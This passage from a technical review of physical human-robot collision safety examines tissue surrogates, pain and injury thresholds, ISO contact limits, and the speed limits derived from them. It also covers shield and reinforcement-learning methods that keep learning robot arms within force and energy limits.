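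A surrogate has to be able to show the injury being studied. Dead tissue doesn't bleed, so it can't bruise as a living hand does. In the 2024 study of free contact, 268 collisions left only an imprint, and Kirschner and colleagues could not determine which of these would have become bruises. The 2026 energy limits mark the onset of open wounds, so a robot that stays within them may still bruise people. The German Aerospace Center's researchers did set their limit at bruising, but they had to infer bruises from damage to the tissue.

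Tests on living animals can fill this gap, though they injure the animals. Sugiura, Ikarashi and colleagues (2022), in *In vivo impact tests assuming human–robot contact*, dropped weights on anaesthetized pigs to find the conditions under which bleeding begins beneath the skin. In similar tests, Terakado, Nishimoto and Sugiura (2023), in *Effect of Impact Loading Conditions on Soft Tissue Bruise Injury*, found that slow, high-energy impacts caused bleeding in the fatty tissue, while other conditions caused it elsewhere. A single energy limit for bruising may therefore be too simple.

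The surrogate must also fail at the same load as a human body, or at a load with a known relation to the human one. Pig skin looks doubtful on this requirement. In the clamped tests, Kirschner and colleagues made another 117 drops on chicken drumsticks for comparison. The wedge cut pig skin at an average of 1,279 newtons and chicken skin at 93. Skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, compared with 1 to 6 for a pig and 0.6 to 1.5 for a chicken, but thickness alone does not determine the force that would cut a human finger, which may not lie between those two values.

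The evidence for bone is better. The metal sheet damaged the bones of pig claws at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. Other researchers had clamped fingers from dead bodies in car windows, and most of the fingers began to fracture between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, with outliers as low as 291. Pig claws may therefore be a fair substitute for human fingers in studying bone damage, but an uncertain one for skin injuries and unsuitable for bruises.

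Donated human tissue avoids the differences between species, but it is still dead. *Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading* describes impacts on 21 donated hands, which the researchers then scanned and dissected to find damage to the finger joints. A machine can be consistent from test to test but has no tissue to dissect. The mechanical forearm in *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* is meant to predict mild bruises and cuts from how an arm responds to a blow. Its designers struck both the device and a human volunteer and found that the two responded very similarly.

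This comparison is the most direct way to validate a surrogate, but with a living volunteer it can only cover blows that do no serious harm. Researchers can only extrapolate the match to higher loads. They would face the same difficulty with a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to behave like a person with given traits, if they could compare it with real people only in harmless conversations.

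### Do the errors fall on the cautious side?

A surrogate can be imperfect if its errors make the limits too strict. Some of the researchers' arguments that their surrogates err in this way are sound. For example, Kirschner and colleagues suggest applying results from clamped claws to a free hand, which is cautious, as later pendulum tests confirmed.

Haddadin and colleagues argue that their tests on dead tissue resemble a worst case, because the tissue has no muscle tone, its skin lacks the natural tension of living skin, and it can't move out of the way. Pulling away helps when a robot squeezes someone slowly, but it comes too late in a fast blow. When the lightweight arm struck the dummy's head, the peak of the force was over within about 10 milliseconds. Tensed belly muscles might protect a living person's organs, but living skin may also split more easily because it is taut. The drop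 tests could not show which effect is larger.

The difference between species may also make the limits too lenient. Slaughterhouses treat pig carcasses with heat, which toughens the skin. This was one reason for the comparison with chicken. Kirschner and colleagues consider pig tissue robust and assume that human limits "will not be higher", though they expect them to be similar. If human limits are lower, a robot that stays within the pig limits could cut people.

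A small number of tests can also miss injuries. The clamped tests included only three repeats of each condition. If a certain blow would cut one finger in five, three tries have a $0.8^3$, or 51%, chance of producing no cut, and even six tries have a 26% chance. The German Aerospace Center's researchers moved their line below the lowest injury on record, but this does not protect against injuries that went unseen because there were too few tests.

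Comparing pig feet with human hands would show whether the energy limits are too high or too low. The Munich researchers want to do as much as possible with dead tissue first, so that fewer tests on living subjects are needed. When they published their limits in February 2026, nobody had tested human tissue under the same conditions.

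## How does a pain threshold become a speed limit?

The volunteer studies found a wide range of pain thresholds for each point of the body, but a robot's controller needs a single limit for each body part. Somebody therefore has to decide how many people the limit should protect. The limit should preferably be a speed, because the controller sets the arm's speed directly, while the force of a collision also depends on the person. Engineers can calculate that speed from the chosen threshold and the colliding masses.

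### Choosing a percentile

The Magdeburg researchers first fitted a curve to their thresholds. If $q$ is the share of people who feel pain by the time the force reaches $y$ newtons, their model is

$$\ln y = b + a\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q = 0.5$ the last term is zero, so $b$ is the logarithm of the median threshold. The other constant, $a$, describes how much people differ. For a blunt object clamping the back of the hand, the researchers estimated $b = 4.67$ and $a = 0.28$, which puts the median at $e^{4.67}$, or 107 newtons. The 75th percentile is

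$$y = e^{4.67 + 0.28\ln 3} \approx 145 \text{ newtons}.$$

The 5th percentile, with $\ln(0.05/0.95)$ in place of $\ln 3$, is about 47 newtons.

Three people in four already feel pain at 145 newtons, the 75th-percentile limit, so the limit protects 25% of people from pain, not 75%. At 47 newtons, one person in twenty feels pain.

The Magdeburg researchers proposed limits at the 75th percentile because the clamping pressures in ISO's 2016 specification correspond to it. Han and colleagues also cited the specification when they used the same percentile in 2022. The choice therefore goes back to the committee that wrote the specification, and it was a value judgement, since the measurements don't determine which percentile to use. Lucas and colleagues summarize the specification as forbidding collisions that exceed a person's pain threshold, but a limit at the 75th percentile allows such collisions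 for most people.

This choice is defensible because DGUV asks only that the strain on people be "low and tolerable". The volunteers stopped at the first slight pain, and injury usually takes considerably more force. Researchers choose a more cautious percentile for injuries. In their 2026 database, Kirschner and colleagues set each energy limit at the 5th percentile of the energies that had caused that injury. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated across people and the second across damaging collisions in a series of tests.

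A stricter percentile for pain would rest on weaker evidence. The team clamped the hands of 40 people in this way, so only about two fall below the 5th percentile, and its estimated value of 47 newtons depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Even for the 75th percentile, the 95% confidence interval runs from 116 to 184 newtons.

The limits also depend on the assumed mix of men and women. Where sex made a difference, the researchers added a term for the share of men and set that share at 70%. They therefore proposed a limit of 80 newtons for blunt clamping of the breastbone. According to their model, that force would hurt about 61% of men and 93% of women. For an all-female workforce, the 75th percentile would be about 51 newtons. Women make up less than 30% of workers in European manufacturing, so the assumption is slightly cautious for an average factory, but not for a plant that employs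 mostly women.

### From force to speed

The next step uses the spring model from the pendulum tests. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through it in detail. Tissue of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with a force $F$ has stored an energy

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k},$$

so every force limit implies an energy limit. Clamped tissue has to absorb all the robot's energy of motion, so for an effective mass $m$ the highest permitted speed follows from $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$:

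$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}}.$$

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, list energy limits for several body parts and shapes. For a hand, they take 0.49 joules from the ISO standard for blunt contact and 0.02 joules from the pig-claw tests for a clamped hand and a sharp corner. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms may then move at

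$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.49}{5}} \approx 0.44 \text{ m/s} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.02}{5}} \approx 0.09 \text{ m/s}.$$

To cover 40 centimetres, the arm needs about 0.9 seconds with a blunt gripper and 4.5 seconds with a sharp corner.

For a hand that can swing away, with $m_R$ and $m_H$ again the effective masses of robot and body part, the permitted speed rises to

$$v = \sqrt{2E\,\frac{m_R+m_H}{m_R\,m_H}}.$$

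The standard assigns a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The blunt limit of 0.49 joules then allows a speed of 1.35 metres per second, about three times the limit for a clamped hand.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the specification's values for the skull and forehead as a force limit of 130 newtons, a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. At the force limit, the modelled tissue is compressed by 0.87 millimetres and stores 0.056 joules of energy. That energy limit allows the same 5-kilogram arm to approach at up to 0.22 metres per second if the head is free to move, and up to 0.15 if the head is against a wall.

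Zanella and colleagues found that the standard lowers the permitted force when a robot slowly clamps a body part, but still calculates the speed limit with a formula that assumes the body part can recoil. For a trapped hand and a 5-kilogram robot arm, the formula allows about three times the correct speed, which produces about three times the permitted force. The error is largest for the neck, hands and arms, which are soft and light.

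Some robot controllers err by being too cautious. The controller in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) always keeps the robot's entire kinetic energy below what the tissue may absorb. Zanella and colleagues consider the robot needlessly slow under this rule when nothing can trap the person.

For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard doubles the permitted force everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face. The Magdeburg results suggest that a factor of two is often too high. With a blunt surface, the 75th percentile for a blow to the back of the hand was 252 newtons, 1.7 times the value for clamping. The factor was below two at 16 of the 21 points where the standard doubles the limit.

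The robot's effective mass is uncertain as well. The standard takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, which comes to about 5.5 kilograms for an unloaded Franka Panda, a common research arm. In reality the effective mass changes with the arm's posture, much as a punch from a straight arm differs from one with a bent elbow. Robot engineers calculate it as

$$m_R = \frac{1}{u^{\top} J M^{-1} J^{\top} u},$$

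where $M$ describes how hard the joints are to accelerate, $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and $u$ is the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues note that the standard's estimate is often too high, which makes the arm slower than necessary, but in some postures it is too low and allows an unsafe speed. Designers can also exploit the difference. For their screwdriver test in 2024, Kirschner and colleagues chose a posture with an effective mass of only 1.5 kilograms, at which 0.02 joules allows 0.16 metres per second instead of 0.09.

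Engineers can also measure the force of a collision with a device that imitates the stiffness of the body. Kirschner and colleagues point out that engineers have to halt production and repeat these costly measurements whenever the application changes. A robot that is still learning changes its movements all the time, so a limit that its software can calculate is far more practical.

### Where the ISO limits came from

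In 2009, the German accident insurers published recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots. Their research institute had drawn the first limits on impact force, clamping force and pressure from injury literature and databases. ISO developed these limits into a table covering 29 points of the body in its 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066.

DGUV's accounts differ on where the limits in that table came from. Its description of the Mainz pain map says that both the force and the pressure limits came from the volunteers there. A later DGUV project report states that the limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had ever verified them in experiments with people. The Magdeburg researchers' explanation makes sense of both accounts: the Mainz volunteers supplied the pressure limits for clamping, while the limits for blunt contact and for blows were preliminary estimates from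 the literature.

The Magdeburg tests were meant to replace those estimates. When the tests ended in 2019, DGUV (2019) considered the data sufficient to set verified limits for every body location in the specification, and the insurers sent the results to the standards committees. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that work on the new standard took nearly eight years. Yet according to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition, ISO 10218-2, adopted the 2016 contact limits unchanged as its Annex M. DGUV expects the next revision to take the Magdeburg results into account.

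Researchers measured the thresholds, but an ISO committee decides which limits to publish. ISO says it gave robot makers, the firms that install robots, safety authorities, employers and trade unions the opportunity to take part in the drafting. The working group's convenor, Roberta Nelson Shea, works for the robot maker Universal Robots. It matters which of these groups take part, because a limit that is too strict costs robot makers money and one that is too lenient can hurt workers.

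### Whom the limits leave out

The 2025 standard covers workplaces where the only people near the robot are working adults. ISO excludes places open to the public or to adults who don't work there. It also excludes household and service robots, health care, aids for people with physical impairments, and machines that lift or transport people. A care robot that helps an old woman out of bed therefore falls outside the standard for several reasons.

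These exclusions match the data, which came from healthy adults of working age. But some working adults also differ from the volunteers. Lucas and colleagues, for example, cite research in which obese people had significantly lower pain thresholds.

People use the limits outside the group that researchers measured. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a robot arm that worked close to participants with disabilities. Its researchers calculated a collision force of about 31 newtons and judged the arrangement safe because the specification allows 65 newtons even on the face, the most sensitive part.

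The Magdeburg model predicts that, even among healthy people, a blunt object pressing on the chewing muscle with 31 newtons would hurt about 64%, and at 65 newtons almost 90%. The Magdeburg researchers proposed a limit of 40 newtons for that muscle. Staying below the limit therefore didn't rule out pain, though this doesn't mean that the arm would have injured anyone. If some participants could not easily move away or say that they were hurt, they would also have lacked the volunteers' means of protecting themselves.

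### Why Magdeburg and Mainz disagree

The Magdeburg researchers checked the Mainz pressures by pressing a plunger of the same shape against a control group of 11 people. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures averaged 2.8 times the Magdeburg ones. The two laboratories nearly agreed on the pelvis, at 255 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 277 in Magdeburg, but for the abdominal muscle the figures were 335 in Mainz and 49 in Magdeburg.

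The Magdeburg researchers doubt the higher figure, 335 newtons per square centimetre, because Mainz also reported a total force of only 36 newtons at that point. Soft tissue tends to spread a load evenly. If even one square centimetre of the plunger had carried that pressure, the total force would have been at least 335 newtons.

The pressure sensor may be the cause. Both laboratories used a film that left gaps near the plunger's rounded edges, and both filled the gaps with estimates. The Magdeburg software then scaled the pressures so that they added up to the measured force. The researchers found no statement from Mainz on whether anyone had validated its estimates. They also noticed that two Mainz publications give the same numbers, but one labels them 80th percentiles and the other 90th.

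There are some arguments for the Mainz results. The Mainz study tested 100 people, whereas a 90th percentile from 11 people depends heavily on the one or two least sensitive. A plunger that sinks into soft tissue may also press much harder at its rim than in the middle, so a small total force could produce a high pressure at the rim. The Magdeburg researchers began a computer simulation of the plunger's edges but did not have the budget to finish it, so they could not confirm their own estimates.

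The Korean results support the Magdeburg findings. The 90th percentiles from Park and colleagues were on average only about 1.2 times the Magdeburg values for men, and Han and colleagues found in 2022 that pain began below the specification's limits. The pressure limits are therefore probably too high, at least over soft tissue. The separate force limits offer some protection when a large part of the robot presses on somebody. An error in the pressure limits matters most with a small tool, because the pressure reaches its limit while the total force is still low.

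### Sharp edges

The standard's limit for a blunt object clamping a hand is 0.49 joules, but the limit for a sharp corner, based on the pig-claw data, is 0.02 joules, about 25 times lower. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp object clamps somebody.

The standard's limits were never meant for such objects. As Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge, the limits apply to blunt contact over at least one square centimetre, and the standards advise designers to avoid edges and corners. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that when Nelson Shea presented the specification in 2016, she herself asked whether an application is acceptable if a weak, inherently safe robot is handling a knife.

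Kirschner and colleagues reply that factories can't always avoid edges, because a robot that drives screws needs a screwdriver and one that assembles electronics has to hold circuit boards. Unlike the advice to avoid edges, the pig-claw limits give robot designers numbers to work with, though nobody has confirmed those limits on human hands.

According to Thumm and colleagues, the standard has a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, a 5-kilogram arm carries 0.16 joules, eight times the limit for a clamped hand and a sharp corner. Even a blunt arm exceeds the 0.49-joule limit for a hand once its effective mass is above about 16 kilograms. The rule is convenient because it ignores the robot's mass and shape, but this also means it can treat harmful contacts as safe.

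### Do pain limits make robots needlessly slow?

Several researchers who measured pain think it may be too strict a criterion. The Magdeburg team expects limits set at the onset of pain to make robots slow, and calls for discussion of basing some limits on the onset of injury instead. Kirschner and colleagues call zero tolerance for pain a conservative assumption. If bruising takes three times as much force as pain, then under the spring model an arm limited by bruising can move three times as fast as one limited by pain.

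Zanella and colleagues answer that there is little accurate data on mild injuries, so a pain limit is the safer substitute. The direct tests of bruising in volunteers covered only the hand and arm, and some of the Mainz volunteers bruised from contact that was only just painful. The existing limits are also less strict than their critics suggest, because they are set at the 75th percentile, where three in four people would feel pain.

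Cautious assumptions also cause much of the slowness. Zanella and colleagues calculated the permitted speeds of a Franka Panda with no tool or load, first using the arm's effective mass, the body part it might hit and the knowledge that nothing could trap the person. They then replaced this information with cautious assumptions. The table gives the resulting speeds in metres per second.

| Body part | Full knowledge | Standard's mass estimate, clamping possible | Body part also unknown |
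|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Lower arm | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the arm has to treat every possible collision as a blow to the face. Near a hand, it moves at about a twentieth of the speed that full knowledge would allow. Replacing pain limits with injury limits would let it move about three times as fast, while better sensing could increase its speed much more without hurting anyone. But sensing costs money, and Zanella and colleagues note that many small firms prefer a simple installation with worst-case limits.

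They also suggest using the real contact area. The printed force limits are based on a contact area of at most one square centimetre, so by their reasoning a gripper with two square centimetres of contact could move twice as fast. The plunger tests by Lucas and colleagues count against such a simple rule, because the widest plunger caused pain at half the force of the middle one.

Thumm and colleagues estimated how much speed a robot arm can recover with better information. They recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stationary robot, then simulated how an arm would have moved around them. An arm that never exceeded 0.25 metres per second completed 38.5% of the path it would have covered without any safety rule. An arm that tracked the person, and applied the clamped limits only where clamping was possible, completed about 93% with either blunt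 or sharp tools.

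## How can a robot learn near people without exceeding a limit?

A robot that is still learning tries movements that no engineer has checked, so a limit protects people only if something stops the robot from exceeding it. Researchers have either added a safety shield, which checks every movement before the motors carry it out, or trained the robot to stay below the limit. A shield can come with a proof that the robot will stay within the limit, but the proof depends on assumptions about people.

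### A plan that always ends in a stop

Thumm and Althoff put a shield between the learning program and the arm they trained beside an animated worker. Five times a second, the learner chooses a new target position for the arm's six joints. The shield then decides 250 times a second whether the arm may move on towards that target:

1. It plans the next step towards the target, which lasts four milliseconds.
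2. It adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It computes everywhere the person's body could be before the arm has stopped, and everywhere the arm itself would pass.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check.

Reachability analysis computes where something could be after a given time. The shield does this quickly by enclosing each body part and each segment of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Only the arm's path is known in advance, so the shield expands the person's capsules in every direction at 2 metres per second. A whole check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.

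The arm's braking time determines how close a person may come. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second, about a third of a full turn, needs about 0.23 seconds to stop. A hand could travel 45 centimetres in that time, so the arm can move at full speed only while the hand is farther away than that. At a quarter of the speed, the joint stops in 0.075 seconds and the distance shrinks to 15 centimetres. These figures assume emergency braking, which slows the arm much more quickly than it normally speeds up. If it braked as gently as it normally accelerates, it would need more than a second to stop, and the distance would exceed two metres.

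### Why the guarantee does not run out

Checking a single step would not be enough, because the arm might arrive somewhere from which it could no longer stop in time. Thumm and Althoff rule this out by induction. Write $B_k$ for the verified braking plan that the arm has at step $k$. The arm starts at rest, so $B_0$ is simply to stay still. At every later step,

$$B_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \text{the braking part of the new plan} & \text{if the new plan passes the check,} \\ \text{what remains of } B_k & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

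In both cases the arm still has a verified way to stop, so it has one at every step. The old plan remains valid even though the person has moved since the shield checked it, because the check allowed for every movement the person could make before the arm came to rest.

The proof does not depend on the learner, so it holds even if the learner is untrained or badly trained, and it covers the 5,000 random steps at the start of training. But it requires a stop state, which the agent can always reach and in which it is assumed to do no harm. For this arm, the stop state is standing still. Thumm and Althoff count a collision as safe if the person walks into the motionless arm.

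### Learning behind the shield

The arm trained for 6,000 episodes with the shield and 6,000 without it. When the targets were random, the unshielded arm collided dangerously with the person in about 20% of episodes, or some 1,200 times if that rate held throughout, while the shielded arm never did. By the end, both reached the target in about 65% of episodes, although the unshielded arm had learned slightly faster. In most of the shielded arm's failures, the person was in the way of the target. In about 10% of all episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm.

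In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person, but the unshielded arm never did. It hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that. Each collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm rarely got far enough to discover that a detour would work, while the shielded arm just stopped and could try something else. Thumm and Althoff also penalized the unshielded arm heavily for collisions, but this did not help.

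The experiment produced no dangerous collisions, as the proof predicts, so it mainly confirms that the software implements the proof correctly. It can't confirm that real people behave as the proof assumes. The researchers represented the person with a single recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. They shifted the recording by up to 20 centimetres and started it up to a second late, but it couldn't react to the arm.

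### Letting the robot touch people

This shield never lets the moving arm touch anyone, so it suits speed and separation monitoring but not power and force limiting. Thumm and colleagues extended it into SARA shield, short for "Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis". Their shield also plans one step and a stop, but it accepts the plan if, for every segment of the arm, every body part and every moment until the stop,

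$$\text{no contact is possible} \;\lor\; \left(\text{only free contact is possible} \land T < T_{\text{free}}\right) \;\lor\; \left(\text{clamping is possible} \land T < T_{\text{clamp}}\right).$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $T$ is the kinetic energy the arm could bring to the contact. The limits $T_{\text{free}}$ and $T_{\text{clamp}}$ depend on the body part and the tool's shape, and come from the ISO standard and the tests on pig claws.

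Whether contact is free or clamped matters most for sharp tools. For a sharp corner and a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules in free contact and 0.02 joules in clamped contact, so an arm of the same effective mass may move more than four times as fast when it can't trap the hand.

The shield rules out clamping if it can show that the arm could not trap a body part against a table or wall, or between two of its own segments. This holds if the person cannot reach the gap in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on the arm segment is moving away from the surface. Every point has to be moving away because an elbow can trap a hand while the gripper retreats. For the width of body parts, Thumm and colleagues use the 95th percentile from a German standard and assume that somebody tells the system when an unusually large person works there.

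Two hands, each three centimetres thick, can be trapped in a five-centimetre gap if one lies on top of the other, even though either hand alone would fit. The shield therefore treats body parts that might touch as one larger part, with their combined thickness and the lowest of their limits.

In free contact with a hand, the shield allows 2.0 joules for a wedge but only 0.49 for a blunt tool, even though a wedge is no gentler. The blunt limit marks the onset of pain, while the wedge limit comes from tests for cut skin on dead pig tissue, which can't show pain. A robot with a wedge-shaped tool could therefore stay within its limit and still hurt someone.

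### How much work gets done

Thumm and colleagues tested seven safety rules in simulation, using the recorded movements of six people. Each person had done five tasks for three minutes, which gave 30 trials, and the simulated arm moved between two positions on the same table. The results table shows how much of its path the arm completed under each rule, as a percentage of what it would have covered without any rule, and whether the rule guarantees safety under the researchers' assumptions.

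| Rule | Blunt tool | Sharp tool | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 | 38.5 | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2 | 59.2 | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s while anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5 | 64.5 | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, as Haddadin and colleagues did | 83.4 | 80.4 | No |
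| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3 | 82.3 | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6 | 92.5 | Yes |

The fixed stop zone did so badly because people worked at the robot's table throughout, so the arm hardly ever moved. Constant slow speed keeps the arm moving, but it can't guarantee safety with sharp tools. The method of Haddadin and colleagues lacks a guarantee because it assumes the person stands still. Most of the gain over the 2022 shield comes from allowing gentle contact, and recognizing when clamping is impossible adds another ten percentage points.

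People might behave differently beside a moving robot, so Thumm and colleagues ran their shield on a real arm with a sharp tool while a user did the same tasks. The arm completed 93.7% of its unshielded path, compared with 55.9% under the rule that stops at the last moment, so the simulation seems to have been reasonably accurate. In both comparisons, however, the arm followed a fixed path, so the results show how much a shield slows a working robot but not how well a robot learns with a shield that allows contact.

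### Testing the energy limits

To check that the arm stayed within its limits, the researchers made it collide with instruments. For clamped contact, they used a force sensor with adjustable stiffness to imitate different body parts, and set the shield to treat the sensor as a body part. They tested each of four tool shapes five times on each of five imitated body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded the limit.

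Thumm and colleagues tested free contact by having the arm strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms. A pendulum of mass $m$ that swings up to a height $h$ has received energy $E = mgh$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For example, 0.7 joules lifts a 4.1-kilogram pendulum by 1.7 centimetres. They set five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules, and in 145 collisions the pendulum never received more energy than the limit.

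This is weaker evidence than it looks because the pendulum's swing gives only a minimum for the arm's energy. The pendulum receives all of that energy only if its mass equals the arm's and the collision is perfectly elastic. In the faster collisions, the pendulum received far less energy than the limit, but Thumm and colleagues suspect that these collisions were not elastic. The arm may therefore have carried more energy than the pendulum received. In a collision with a person, some of that extra energy could go into the tissue.

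Engineers can also use the limits to check a robot's movements without running the shield. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes such a check on a factory robot. In blunt contact, the robot's gripper would have carried at most 0.295 joules, less than the 0.49 allowed for a hand but more than the 0.11 allowed for a face. To meet the face limit, the robot would have had to slow from 70% of its normal speed to about 43%. Its engineers considered contact with the head unlikely because the robot stayed below 1.2 metres. That is reasonable when people stand upright, but someone bending down to pick up a part could bring their head within the robot's reach.

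### What the proof assumes

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that guarantees of this kind hold only if the underlying models of contact and injury are right. SARA shield also depends on several assumptions about the person and the workplace:

- No part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. The 2022 shield assumed 2.
- Sensors locate every body part within a known error and delay. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system did this.
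- The arm follows its planned path within a known error.
- The shield has a map of everything the arm could press someone against.
- The person does not actively move into a hurtful contact.

The last assumption covers more than recklessness. The energy check counts only the robot's speed, not the person's. Suppose a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms swings at 1.6 metres per second into a robot arm that has already stopped and does not give way. The hand would absorb $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times 1.6^2 \approx 0.77$ joules, more than the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact. Knocking a hand against a table has the same effect, so it seems fair not to hold the robot responsible. But the proof limits only what the robot does, so it does not rule out every way the person could be hurt.

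Stopping can still cause harm, because a robot arm that stops with someone's hand pinned against the table may go on squeezing. SARA shield limits the impact but not the lasting pressure, so designers have to add a reaction that relieves it. In the tests, a force sensor triggered the reaction within a tenth of a second.

Few factories would ask workers to wear tracking markers. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the markers with two cameras, and the assumed top speed with a learned prediction of where each body joint would go. Each prediction includes an estimate $\sigma$ of its uncertainty. The researchers divided each prediction's error by $\sigma$ on recordings held out of training, and found the value $\alpha$ that this ratio almost never exceeded. The shield then assumes the joint lies within a sphere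 of radius $\alpha\sigma$ around the predicted position. This method, called conformal prediction, reduced the volume the robot has to avoid by a factor of 7.6.

However, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The researchers bounded the rate of dangerous failures at 0.95 per million hours, just within the range commonly required of collaborative robots. That bound applies to people who move like those in the test data and spend only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If failures increase in proportion to the time people are present, someone who worked there all day would face a rate about 26 times higher, well outside the range. The system checks its input for unfamiliar poses and falls back on earlier predictions when it detects one, but it can miss some.

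### Penalizing force in training

A shield needs a good model of the arm and the person. Other researchers have let the robot learn gentle contact in simulation, where it can exceed the limit without hurting anyone. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pick small objects such as screws from a person's open palm, where some contact is hard to avoid. They set the limit at 50 newtons and simulated the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram.

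An arm rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded the 50-newton limit in 52% of attempts. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13%. With the final version of the reward, which gave gentleness twice the weight and discouraged jerky movements and fast approaches, the arm exceeded the limit in 0.2% of attempts and succeeded in about 87%.

The reward formula helps to explain why training alone does not enforce the limit. Leaving aside the terms for smoothness and approach, an arm that reaches the object with a contact force of $F$ newtons earns

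$$500 + 2\,(50 - F).$$

A contact of 10 newtons earns 580 points and one of 100 newtons earns 400. The reward therefore favors gentle contact, but a contact at twice the limit still earns far more than never reaching the object. The reward falls at the same rate above and below the 50-newton limit, so crossing it carries no extra penalty. A contact would have to reach 300 newtons before the penalty for force cancelled out the bonus for success.

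Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that the trained arm alone can't guarantee safety. For tests with people, they added a simple shield that slows the gripper whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force always stayed below 10 newtons, and in most cases below 3. These results are encouraging, but the participants were told to be careful and sometimes adjusted their hands to help the robot.

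The shield's guarantee is less certain than these results. Its calculation uses an effective mass of 0.93 kilograms for the arm, which allows a speed of 0.80 metres per second. If the effective mass were 3 kilograms in some posture, the arm would carry almost a joule at that speed, about twice the standard's limit for a hand. Mulkana and colleagues also chose 0.30 joules empirically. According to the spring model, that much energy keeps the force on a clamped hand below 50 newtons only if the tissue compresses by at least a millimetre for every 4 newtons or so.

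### Capping force in training

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a humanoid robot for tasks that consist largely of contact, such as hugging people and helping them stand up. In their model, a virtual spring pulls each part of the robot's upper body towards its intended position. The farther a person pushes an arm away from that position, the harder the spring pulls back, so the researchers capped the pull at a value between 5 and 15 newtons. They rewarded the robot for moving as the model would. The cap is one of the robot's inputs, so a user can change it without retraining.

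When someone tried to pull free of a simulated hug, the robot's hand pushed back with about 10 newtons, while a robot trained without such forces pushed back with more than 20. The researchers also pushed the real robot's arm aside with a force gauge. With the cap set at 10 newtons, the arm gave way at about that force. For two robots trained in other ways, the force peaked at 25 and 51 newtons.

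But the cap applies to the model's spring, and the robot has only learned to imitate the model. Training penalized the robot for unsafe force only when it exceeded the cap by more than 10 newtons, because a stricter penalty could have made it too cautious. Lu and colleagues report that the real robot occasionally exceeded the cap by 1 to 3 newtons. An overshoot that small would rarely matter in a hug, but the method doesn't prevent larger ones.

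Software can also limit a real robot's force while it learns. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) had an arm learn to plug industrial connectors together, a task that involves no contact with people. The software allows up to 30 newtons while the arm moves freely and lowers the limit to 5 newtons once the arm touches something. After three hours of practice, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts and was faster than a human expert. When the researchers commanded it to push against a rigid stop with 20 newtons, the force settled near 5 newtons after about 0.3 seconds. That would protect a person from lasting pressure, but it may not protect them from a fast blow, whose force peaks much sooner.

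### Which limit should the robot obey?

Both a shield and a trained-in cap depend on a limit that somebody else has measured. To justify their highest cap, Lu and colleagues imagined that all 15 newtons pressed on a patch of skin half a centimetre square. The pressure would be

$$\frac{15 \text{ N}}{0.25 \text{ cm}^2} = 60 \text{ N/cm}^2,$$

half of the 120 newtons per square centimetre that ISO's 2016 specification allows on the chest. But *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the Magdeburg study, proposes a limit of only 50 for clamping the breastbone or the chest muscle. The same robot would therefore pass the published limit and fail the proposed one.

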